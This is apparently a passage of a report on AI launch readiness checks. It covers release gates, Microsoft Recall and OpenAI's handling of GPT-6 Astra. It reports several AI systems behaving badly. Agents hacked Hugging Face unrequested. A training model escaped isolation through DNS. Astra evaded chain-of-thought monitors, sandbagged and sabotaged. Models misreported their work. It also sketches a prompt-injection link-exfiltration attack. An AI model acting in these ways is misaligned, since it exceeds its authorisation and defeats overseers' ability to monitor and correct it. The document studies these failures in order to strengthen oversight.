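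The check also covers the people who would have to turn off a feature. If the rota lists only "the safety team" for Saturday night, nobody knows who is supposed to answer. The reviewer calls without warning at a bad hour to see whether a named person picks up, can log in, and may turn off a feature without asking permission first. Google tries to avoid single points of failure, including people, and wants any team member to be able to follow the written procedure in an emergency. A launch plan should also name substitutes. Warner and colleagues add, using numbers they say they made up, that a team working at 80% of its capacity can absorb 5–10% more work, but not 40–80% more.

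The sign-up system has to enforce the user cap. The reviewer tries to open account number 5,001, tries to use one invitation twice, and looks for other ways in, such as a phone app with its own sign-up page. Sending only 5,000 invitations isn't enough, because many invitation systems let users invite their friends. If each of the 5,000 can invite three people, the assistant could have 20,000 users before any newcomer invites anyone. A cap on users also fails to limit use when the product acts on its own. Google found that the number of users stops predicting the load once apps send requests without anyone touching them. If the assistant ran tasks overnight, it would need a limit on tasks as well.

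For each deferred item, the reviewer asks the owner whether they have accepted the job and have time to finish it by the deadline. An entry such as "Youth team, third quarter" fails because it lacks a named person and an exact date. For an independent audit, the reviewer needs to see a signed contract with a start date, not just an informal email from an auditor. The reviewer also tests what happens if the item is late, for example by setting the system's clock forward and checking whether sign-up closes.

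The check should be strict about this because deferred work soon has to compete with new features. Warner and colleagues write that teams typically launch, collect feedback and move on to the next set of features, while the technical problems they postponed cause more and more bugs and rollbacks. They still accept that a team can put off some fixes until after launch, and suggest a table listing each risk, how it would show up, the planned remedy and its status.

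All of this evidence describes the product on the day of the test, so the reviewer's last step, as close to the launch as possible, is to compare what the team tested with what it is about to launch. The comparison covers the model, its standing instructions, the filters, the tools, any outside services and the group of users. Software can do much of this by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. If a file changes, so does its hash. Relying on someone's opinion that there have been only small changes since the test is risky for an AI product. A company that rents its model also needs the supplier's version number. If the supplier won't keep a version fixed, the company can rerun a short set of tests on launch day and regularly afterwards.

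### One failed item stops the launch

The reviewer now has a result for each blocking item, and the launch passes only if every blocking item passes. Averaging the results can hide a serious failure, though some companies will prefer it because a single number is easy to present and seems fair to a team that has done most things well. Suppose four items score 98, 97, 96 and 40 out of 100, where the 40 is for handing users in crisis over to staff. The average is 82.75, so the launch would pass with a threshold of 80, even though some users in crisis would never get a call back.

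A different average doesn't solve this. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, and it drops more than the ordinary average does when one score is low. Here it is 77.7, so the launch fails. But if the lowest score were 50 instead of 40, the geometric mean would be 82.2 and the launch would pass.

Requiring every item to pass will sometimes stop a product whose safeguards are good enough, because tests can wrongly fail a sound safeguard. If each test does this 5% of the time, independently of the others, a product with ten sound blocking items will be wrongly stopped about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With three items, as for the invented assistant, the figure is about 14%. This is a good reason to keep the list of blocking items short and the tests large, but it doesn't justify averaging the results.

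Two proposals from 2026 build rules of this kind into software that helps decide whether to release an AI system. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes software that scores an AI agent from 0 to 100 on four things: its behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and information, its compliance with relevant rules, and the organisation's ability to control it. The software combines the four with a geometric mean and then applies *hard-block rules*. If it finds a critical safety failure or a prohibited use, for example, it caps the final score at 64, one point below the minimum for even a qualified approval. The report also shows the uncapped score, so a team whose agent is blocked can tell whether its new versions are improving, and other launch gates could usefully do the same.

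Bousetouane tested the index on 12 set-ups, which combined three models, two fields (healthcare and finance) and either weak or fuller instructions and controls. Each set-up got its score from 25 test turns, then passed or failed based on 10 more turns with different traps. Eight failed and four passed. The index's ranking accuracy was 0.98, where 1 means that every failing set-up scored below every passing one.

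This provides almost no evidence about the hard-block rules. The six blocked set-ups scored below 57 before the software applied its cap of 64, so the cap changed none of their scores. The study contains no case in which a rule caught a failure hidden by a good average. Two other set-ups failed without a block.

Some of the published figures also don't fit together. Every failing set-up had a behaviour score of 52.04 or less, and every passing one scored 96 or more. That score alone separates the two groups completely, so it should give a ranking of 1, but the paper reports 0.80. It also reports that the cap raised the ranking from 0.97 to 0.98, which is impossible if the cap changed no scores. The traps came from the testing tool of ProofAgent.ai, where Bousetouane works. A larger run of 10,000 turns measured how often the agents failed, but didn't test whether the release decisions were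 right.

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, evidence that nobody collected. Its software checks systems that answer questions from a client's documents, and gives one of four verdicts: promote, manual review, block or not evaluable. Under its "no implicit pass" rule, missing evidence can lead to "manual review" or "not evaluable", but never to "promote". If the model that grades the answers returns malformed output, the software records a failure and sends the case to a person. The software blocks the whole version if any single case is blocked.

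The rule catches missing evidence only if something records that it is missing. The paper's formula gives "promote" to any case with at least one result and no recorded failure. A case could therefore still get "promote" when a test never ran and left no record, unless the company checks the results against a list of those it expects.

Zeloni and colleagues couldn't publish their clients' data, so they tested two parts of the software separately. They first compared two grading models on 1,200 answers from a public collection. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the cheaper model scored 0.603 at distinguishing answers the documents supported from those they didn't. Nothing in its output suggested a problem, since it made no formatting errors and its explanations were plausible throughout. The stronger model scored 0.783 overall, but only 0.62 on legal contracts. Before a company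 lets one model grade another's safety tests, it should compare the grading model's results with human grades on its own kind of material.

Zeloni and colleagues tested the statistical part of the gate on simulated versions whose true pass rate had dropped by five percentage points. The gate still promoted between 22.2% and 35.1% of these worsened versions, depending on the number of test cases, while a simple comparison of pass rates promoted 29.3% to 41.8%. The improvement is modest, and the gate also held back 23.8% to 48.6% of versions that hadn't changed. A more lenient setting was sometimes no better than the simple comparison. The simulation didn't test the "no implicit pass" rule, and they state that their results on grading don't validate the full release gate.

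The two proposals overlap, because Bousetouane's index also rules out approval when required evidence is missing. A company can apply both rules without software by marking each blocking item as passed, failed or not shown, and launching only if every item passed. The case for doing this rests on arithmetic and common sense, and neither study shows that such a gate reduces harm to users.

Automated gates are most useful for repeating the same check after every change, which no team of five could do by hand. They can compare versions, rerun test conversations and confirm that sign-up is closed, but they can't check whether the night staff will answer. A company also has to decide what people review after the gate has run. Zeloni and colleagues require human review only for versions that the gate didn't promote, so a worse version that passes the gate may reach users without anyone looking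 at it.

### The assistant's crisis response

The invented company can't launch until its crisis item passes, which requires that no reply encourages self-harm and no handover to staff takes longer than ten minutes. The reviewer comes from outside the crisis team, following Warner and colleagues' recommendation that one person carry out each launch task and another be responsible for verifying it. The results below are also invented.

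| What the reviewer verifies | What the reviewer did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard is in the launch version | Signed in as an ordinary invited user and wrote a plain message about suicide | A safe reply, and the handover to staff began |
| It holds up when users try to get round it | Had testers write 300 conversations using slang, fiction and requests spread over many messages | No reply encouraged self-harm |
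| Monitoring notices failures | Planted ten unsafe replies in test accounts | All ten raised an alert |
| The off switch and rollback work | Had staff shut the assistant down during a test user's crisis conversation, then restore the previous version | Off in nine minutes, but the user saw only an error page; the rollback worked |
| Named people are on call | Ran 20 surprise drills | 19 handovers took four minutes each, and one took 26 |
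| The system enforces the user cap | Tried to open a 5,001st account | The system refused |
| Deferred work has an owner and a date | Asked the owner of the monthly drills about her plans | She has dates for all six |
| Nothing relevant has changed | Compared the versions tested with the version about to launch | The developer updated the model after the 300 conversations |

The launch stops even though five of the eight rows are fine. The average handover took 5.1 minutes, about half the limit, but every drill must meet the limit and one did not. That drill took place at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and the handover was slow because two staff members had swapped shifts and the alert went to the wrong phone. After correcting the rota, the company should repeat all 20 drills. Repeating only the failed one would mostly show that staff respond when they expect an alert.

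The 300 conversations have to be run again because the model was updated. If a separate program spots the crisis and alerts the staff, the new model may not affect the handover, and the earlier drills might still have counted. If the model itself raises the alert, the drills were out of date as well.

The condition doesn't cover what users see during a shutdown, so the error page doesn't breach it. But a suicidal person whose conversation suddenly turns into an error message may be in more danger than before. The reviewer therefore records a new finding, and the company sorts it with the same tests as any other item. The finding blocks the launch, though the company can fix it easily by showing a crisis line's number on the shutdown page and alerting staff that someone was cut off.

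The user cap matters because the company sized its crisis team for about five serious conversations a week. With 20,000 users there would be about 20 a week, and the drills would no longer show how quickly staff respond. The limited statistical evidence that 300 safe conversations provide about rare failures also restricts how fast the company can let in new users.

### Microsoft Recall

Outsiders found problems in Microsoft's Recall that a readiness check should have caught. Recall is a Windows 11 feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds so that users can search for anything they have seen. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 and planned to offer a preview to all owners of its new Copilot+ PCs on 18 June.

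By the start of June, researchers had shown how easily an attacker could read the data Recall stored. Recall extracted the text from each screenshot and saved it in a database file. Tsai, in *Privacy of Windows Copilot+ Recall*, quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who wrote that the text was unencrypted and that a program could read the file without administrator rights. Willison (2024) pointed out that this gave malicious software a single file to target. His post also includes an account of a test in which Microsoft's own security software detected an ordinary data-stealing program, but its automatic response came too late. According to the news report *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems*, Recall also did little or nothing to leave out sensitive information.

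On 7 June Microsoft announced changes to Recall before its release. The feature would stay off unless the user turned it on. Users would have to set up Windows Hello, which recognises a face, fingerprint or PIN, and prove that they were present before searching. Windows would decrypt the pictures only after that proof, and would also encrypt the search database. Six days later Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) withdrew the broad preview. Recall would go first to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test unfinished versions, "in the coming weeks".

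The post mentions early internal testing, but only to describe how people liked to use Recall. If Microsoft also tested it against attackers before the announcement, either the testers missed the problem or the company didn't act on their findings. A simple test would have been to run ordinary data-stealing software on a signed-in user's account and see what it could get. The post also describes the pictures as encrypted, but a reviewer shouldn't accept such a statement as evidence. Encryption gives little protection against such software if Windows has already unlocked the data for the user.

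Microsoft's June post had promised the Recall preview in the coming weeks, but it took five months. On 31 October Microsoft added to the post that it was taking more time, and on 22 November it opened the preview to Windows Insiders, according to its *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). Copilot+ PCs with AMD and Intel processors could not run it until 6 December. The wider rollout began in April 2025 with a preview update for Windows 11, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft releases KB5055627 update to start the rollout of Recall*. That month Microsoft's *Responsible AI and trustworthy innovation on Windows* (2025) described Recall's pictures as always encrypted and processed in an isolated part of the computer's memory.

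Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* had explained this design in September 2024. According to the update, Microsoft's internal team of attack specialists spent months reviewing the design and trying to break in. An outside security firm did an independent design review and its own attack tests, and Microsoft assessed the feature's possible harms. This work is much closer to a proper readiness check than anything in the June post.

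The post is only Microsoft's own account of the Recall reviews. It doesn't name the outside firm, give the dates or identify the version the firm tested. It also doesn't report what either team found or whether any problems remained unfixed, so readers can't judge whether Recall passed. The wider rollout came seven months later, so the post can't show whether the reviewers looked at the version that people received.

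In 2026 the researcher Alexander Hagenah, who had released a tool for extracting Recall's data in 2024, published a new one. He says it can extract all of Recall's content from a standard Windows account, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. He objects to where Recall sends the content after decrypting it. He didn't break the encryption, which he considers sound, and in PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* he calls the protected area of memory "rock solid".

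Microsoft doesn't consider this a vulnerability. PC Gamer notes that the tool doesn't make Windows do anything new, and that a full fix would probably require overhauling the operating system's foundations. Microsoft is relying partly on users having to prove they are present each time.

Microsoft had said in 2024 that Recall's search window runs outside the protected area and that it treated the window as untrusted. It said that time limits and protection against repeated requests would "limit the impact of malicious queries". This sets no maximum for how much data an attacker could take, so both sides can claim to be right about the new tool. A launch condition could have set one, for example by letting a program on the user's own account copy at most ten pictures after the user unlocks Recall. Reviewers could then have tested that limit before April 2025.

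## How do frontier AI developers tie a model's release to its safeguards?

The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as *frontier models*, publish some of their launch conditions before they have built the models those conditions will cover. The conditions depend on what a model can do, because a model that can break into well-defended computer systems, for example, is dangerous in any product that uses it. Some conditions apply during training, because such a model may be dangerous inside the company before anyone outside has tried it.

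METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares several developers' policies. One common element is a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before the company can put suitable safeguards in place. In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide what its own commitment of this kind required.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still seems to be in force. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. No replacement appears to have come out by early December, and OpenAI applied that version's levels to a new model in November. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with the company's legal duties. When announcing it in May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness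 Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The framework covers only *severe harm*, which by OpenAI's definition means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A chatbot giving one teenager dangerous advice falls far below that threshold, so the framework would not have held back ChatGPT's adult mode. OpenAI handles smaller harms through other rules.

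It tracks three kinds of capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two levels. The table defines the levels in general terms and for cybersecurity, where a *zero-day* is a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about.

| Level | General meaning | In cybersecurity | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The model significantly increases an existing danger | It can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | Have sufficient safeguards before release, and suitable security during development |
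| Critical | The model creates a new kind of danger without precedent | Without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Have sufficient safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified the standard they must meet |

OpenAI's decision to launch a model depends on two reports. Staff begin with automated tests, for which OpenAI has chosen warning scores in advance. Because a serious attacker would try to get round the model's refusals, they test a version that almost never refuses, and they give it the best tools available. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The results go into a *Capabilities Report*.

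The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reads that report and judges whether the model has reached a level. The group considers how sound the tests were, so a score alone doesn't decide the outcome. It can also ask for slower, more thorough studies, such as laboratory trials or tests by outsiders.

For a model at either level, staff then compile a *Safeguards Report*. It lists the ways the severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk would remain. After reading it, the group can make one of three findings:

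- it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and recommends release;
- it needs more evidence about how well the safeguards work;
- the safeguards are not enough, and it recommends stronger ones or different conditions for the release.

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject any recommendation from the advisory group, while a board committee provides oversight. On paper, it is therefore doubtful that the group can stop a launch the leadership wants. The group must also keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

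If OpenAI changes how people can use a model so much that the earlier reports no longer apply, for instance by publishing its weights, the model has to go through the approval process again. But many safeguards carry over from one model to the next, and OpenAI expects that most releases will need little new testing of them.

### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. The pause affected part of the work on Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in.

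On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It paused all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and limited access to networks and tools. It also began monitoring Astra whenever the model worked as an agent. The monitors read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

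OpenAI gave its next update on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had defined its stricter requirements and started to implement them. Some Astra training and testing already met them, but a significant number of jobs were still on hold, as was OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, as saying that people could not proceed with their work until the requirements were met.

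OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used to produce their output. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. If the alert concerned a critical security boundary, staff were supposed to pause the job unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent could do considerable damage in an hour, so the monitoring could not replace the isolation.

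On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the largest run, which was for future versions of Astra, not the one it was about to release. OpenAI said it had first put the new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level.

Strong evidence supported the designation. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently published flaws. During that test, Astra discovered two zero-days and used them. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the host computer.

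In the same post, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to people who defend computer systems, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

In OpenAI's own tests with *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but refusals can't be the only safeguard because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, 20 attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. That figure is illustrative, since real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers and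 the monitoring of suspicious accounts.

OpenAI also had to protect against Astra attacking something on its own initiative, as the company's agents had done in July. It gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems exposed as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. However, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported after the release that an early version of Astra with some safeguards switched off carried out unrequested attacks in simulations more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both results may be right, because the models faced different situations, but they make it hard to predict how Astra would behave in other situations.

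OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reports a further weakness. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI replied that Astra was following instructions in these cases and that it breaks safety restrictions less often overall. That answer is reasonable if the alignment tests are accurate, but the monitors, which had become less reliable, are there in case those tests are wrong.

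The safeguards also affect companies that rent the model. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue. OpenAI warned that the task instead stops for customers who use the model through its API, and that this will sometimes happen to legitimate work. If the invented company ran its assistant on Astra, its readiness check would also have to cover what a user sees when the supplier stops a task halfway.

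### The rule to halt development

Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified the standard that safeguards and security controls must meet. In August the company stopped some of its work on Astra and continued the rest. Whether it broke the rule depends on when the rule took effect and what counts as specifying a standard.

OpenAI says it defined the requirements in the weeks after the July break-in, allowed only Astra jobs that met them to run, and restarted the largest run once the requirements were in place. It didn't designate Astra as Critical until 1 September. If the duty to halt began on that date, OpenAI could say that it already had its standard and no longer needed to halt anything.

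Under this reading, a developer could avoid the halt by delaying the designation while it continued to train the model. The framework partly guards against this by requiring extra safeguards during development as well for models that OpenAI expects to reach Critical. To its credit, OpenAI acted on suspicion alone on 7 August, but it imposed tighter controls rather than a complete halt. The 2025 text doesn't make clear whether "cannot rule out" should have been enough to trigger a halt.

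The standard is also hard to find. The August post describes types of control, such as stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model. In a post on 1 September, four days after the restart, OpenAI said that safeguards at the Critical level must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra for the most dangerous kinds of hacking, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. These goals are sensible, but that post doesn't define "robustly" or "rapidly". OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it apparently did not.

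So OpenAI had specified security requirements of some kind before it restarted the largest run. It probably continued a little Astra work while still writing them. In its announcements, OpenAI never gave a Critical standard that an outsider could check, and it didn't disclose which of the three findings the Safety Advisory Group made.

The new requirements soon failed in one respect. In August OpenAI had described network controls meant to stop one compromised job from reaching the internet by itself. On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, a model in training exploited an error in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. It gained limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The model had used the access to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI's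 monitor caught this, and training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

The monitoring worked when the isolation failed, which is a good argument for having both. But whatever checks OpenAI made before it resumed training did not catch the faulty setting. A readiness check on the isolation would have required running a program inside the training environment and trying every way out, including DNS.

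### What "sufficiently minimize" requires

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, argues that the framework's central requirement, that safeguards sufficiently minimise a risk, hardly commits the company to anything. The requirement is true of every dangerous capability, and it sets no level of assurance, so nobody can tell how much evidence would be enough. OpenAI lists types of argument that could show a model is safe, for example that it refuses robustly or that monitors would catch misuse in time, but it doesn't specify which of them a release needs.

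OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises stronger requirements for what it means in practice to sufficiently minimise a risk. The claim has some merit, because OpenAI is supposed to choose a way to measure how well each safeguard works and a threshold for the result. If it does so honestly and in advance, its staff have a real test to pass. But the public doesn't see the threshold, so it can't tell whether a model met the original one or the company lowered it.

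Astra's release can be compared with the seven parts of a usable launch condition.

| Part | What OpenAI announced about Astra's cyber safeguards |
|---|---|
| Item | Refusals, classifiers and monitoring that keep people from using Astra for serious attacks |
| Owner | The company's leadership, but no individual |
| Evidence | OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, and attacks by internal and outside testers |
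| Threshold | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, without a figure |
| Version and users | GPT-6 Astra for general users, without its most advanced cyber functions |
| Expiry | No date, but OpenAI reviews its safeguards if it finds evidence that they aren't working |
| If missed | More evidence, stronger safeguards or a narrower release |

The most important omission is a threshold for release, as it was with ChatGPT's adult mode. If Astra had refused 80% of the requests instead of 91.5%, the company could still have called that a large improvement on 59% and released the model with the same sentence about minimising risk.

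OpenAI could give its thresholds to an outside body before the tests and let that body report whether the model met them. Two objections to publishing a numerical threshold have some force, but neither prevents this. A defender of the framework could say that a single number would be misleading, since nobody knows how a refusal rate translates into deaths or damage, and that a published threshold would tell attackers roughly how much effort they need.

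*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also objects to the evidence OpenAI accepts that a model won't cause harm on its own. OpenAI can rely partly on how the model behaves in tests. A model trying to get past its overseers could behave well in every test and do something catastrophic only once, after release. Nobody has shown that Astra does this, but the objection has become more serious because OpenAI's newer models show more signs of recognising when they are being tested.

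### When a rival releases first

OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, because OpenAI's caution would then prevent less harm. It must rigorously confirm the other developer's release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

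Attackers who can already use an unprotected model do gain little from a second one, but the clause ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful developer with a comparable model. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attacks and a rival's stopped 50% (both figures are invented), OpenAI could go down to 60% and still be more protective. Another developer with the same clause could then cite two weakly protected competitors, instead of one, to justify reducing its own safeguards.

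*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the clause because it prefers that a company loosen its safeguards openly rather than quietly, but it doesn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra. OpenAI could also loosen its safeguards less visibly, because the advisory group may consider the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it judges a release, and the framework doesn't specifically require OpenAI to announce that.

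OpenAI has since proposed common rules that would make such a clause less necessary, because careful developers would no longer fall behind careless ones. Around the start of December, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman suggested shared limits on how capable models may become. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards each time a model was about to cross a limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

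The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. They would be based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare perplexity scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. For the first limit, the main test of the safeguards would be whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI has admitted that monitoring gets harder as models improve, so its own models might fail the test it proposes.

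### Shelved models and restricted access

OpenAI's clearest refusal to launch a model came in late September, three weeks after Astra's release, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what work it had done. OpenAI did not cite a capability level as the reason. Holding the model back put the company at a real disadvantage in competing for business customers.

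The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) says the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It had also become easier to jailbreak in some respects, and OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the model refuses. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the system card on these points in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks the jailbreak problem was only partly solved.

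The fault in reporting looks similar to one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, and OpenAI compared the new model with the already released GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI published no threshold for this fault either, so outsiders can't tell whether it fixed the problem.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for its ability to speed up AI research. The framework's specific guideline for that level covers only security controls. OpenAI added monitoring and alignment checks, but thezvi considers them only better than nothing and doubts they would be enough when it mattered most.

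Anthropic has relied more on deciding who gets access, as with its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. In February 2026, it dropped its safety policy's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Yet that November it paused the general release of new advanced models. According to InfoCom, it also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

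A company can thus slow down without having promised to, and it may prefer this because it keeps control of the timing. Such a pause is harder for everyone else to rely on, because the company can end it at any time and nobody can say that it ended too soon. OpenAI's framework is better in this respect, despite its vague wording, because people could compare the events of August with a text from the year before.

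Google also limited first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model in the autumn of 2026. Restricted access limits the number of users, but it also selects them by how much the company trusts them, which can matter more. In OpenAI's framework, "trust-based access" is one accepted argument that a release is safe from malicious users. It protects much less against a model that acts without permission. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working for OpenAI's own staff, whom the company trusted.

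### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. A good one also states its assumptions, so that a reviewer can see which ones the conclusion depends on. OpenAI's Safeguards Report already contains most of these elements, since it connects each route to harm with safeguards and an estimate of the remaining risk.

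A list of good test results can't replace a safety case. Suppose Astra fails to refuse 8.5% of jailbreak requests and a classifier catches nine in ten of those (an invented rate). If the classifier's mistakes are independent of the model's, only 0.85% of requests get through. But if the same disguised requests tend to get past both, the figure could be several times higher. Such shared failures are a common problem with layered safeguards. A safety case would have to state that the layers fail independently and give evidence for it, whereas someone reading two separate test scores might not notice the assumption.

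OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody predicted.

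By November, OpenAI had introduced Control Room, a central system that authorises research jobs and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model works as an agent must now have an approved safety case. If Control Room breaks down, no job can get output from a model. This is a good design, because a launch gate should stay closed when it fails.

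Still, in about six weeks OpenAI went from treating safety cases as an aspiration to requiring one for every such job. The documents behind ordinary experiments are probably much thinner than the ones it described in September. Whether the rule holds back dangerous work or just adds paperwork will depend on what an approved case has to contain and who approves it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four outside organisations are due to examine parts of OpenAI's work from within, which could help to answer that question.

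The November rule concerns research, but the stages of development now overlap. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* follows a model from sandboxed research through staff use to external release. Staff use can be riskier than it sounds. OpenAI's employees can give an internal model access to the wider internet, their Slack messages and the company's code, according to IT之家. A safety case written for an isolated training run does not cover a model with those permissions, so each stage needs its own safety case.

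A smaller company can also make a safety case. If the invented assistant launches without web access, its safety case could start from the claim that no web page can make it leak a stored conversation. The main evidence would simply be a reviewer's confirmation that the assistant can't open web pages.

Writing out the argument reveals a gap. A user can paste text from a web page into the chat, and that text may contain hidden instructions. The assistant could then reply with a link that includes part of an old conversation in its address, and clicking the link would send that text to the attacker. The company can prevent this by removing links from replies whenever the assistant has used its memory. It then needs to test whether such a link can still get through, because the claim about web pages now depends on the links being removed.

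## Who can stop a launch, and how do launches get past the check?

When a product fails a readiness check, somebody usually wants to launch it anyway. The invented company's reviewer blocked the assistant's launch because one handover to crisis staff took 26 minutes, but its chief executive might think 19 good drills out of 20 are enough. Whether the launch stays blocked depends on who can overrule the reviewer and whether anyone else would find out.

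### Four ways to make a "no" hold

| Arrangement | Who can override it | What trace an override leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to executives | The executives, by deciding otherwise | The written advice, if somebody keeps it |
| Veto by a named officer or a board | Whoever can replace the officer or the directors | A dismissal, a resignation or a recorded vote |
| Release system that keeps the feature off until the gate record is complete | Anyone with administrator rights, or anyone who enters a false result | An automatic log entry, unless the same person can delete it |
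| Legal duty | Nobody in the company, though it can break the law and risk the penalty | Published documents, and a court case if a regulator brings one |

Advice is the weakest of these because a launch goes ahead unless somebody acts on the advice. OpenAI's leadership can even make decisions without the company's Safety Advisory Group, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A board committee may reverse the leadership's decision, but if it first hears of a problem after launch, it can only withdraw a product that people are already using. Advice carries more weight if executives must send the board written reasons for rejecting it.

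A veto makes one person or body responsible for approving a launch. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on a model. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer was meant to help run the process or to challenge it. The two jobs don't combine well, because an officer who helped plan a launch has a reason to defend it. A board is further from daily pressure, but it knows only what managers and staff tell it.

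A release system reverses the default, so the feature stays off if nobody acts. The invented company could program its sign-up page to admit nobody until the record contains a pass for each of the three blocking items. An override would need two people, one from outside the product team, and the software would immediately email a director. The system can check only that the record is complete, so a reviewer under pressure could still enter a false pass, though doing that under their own name is harder than keeping quiet in a meeting.

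For a small company, the best combination is probably a release system and one named officer who can authorise exceptions. It costs little, and the system automatically records the officer's decisions.

### How published frameworks score on go/no-go rules

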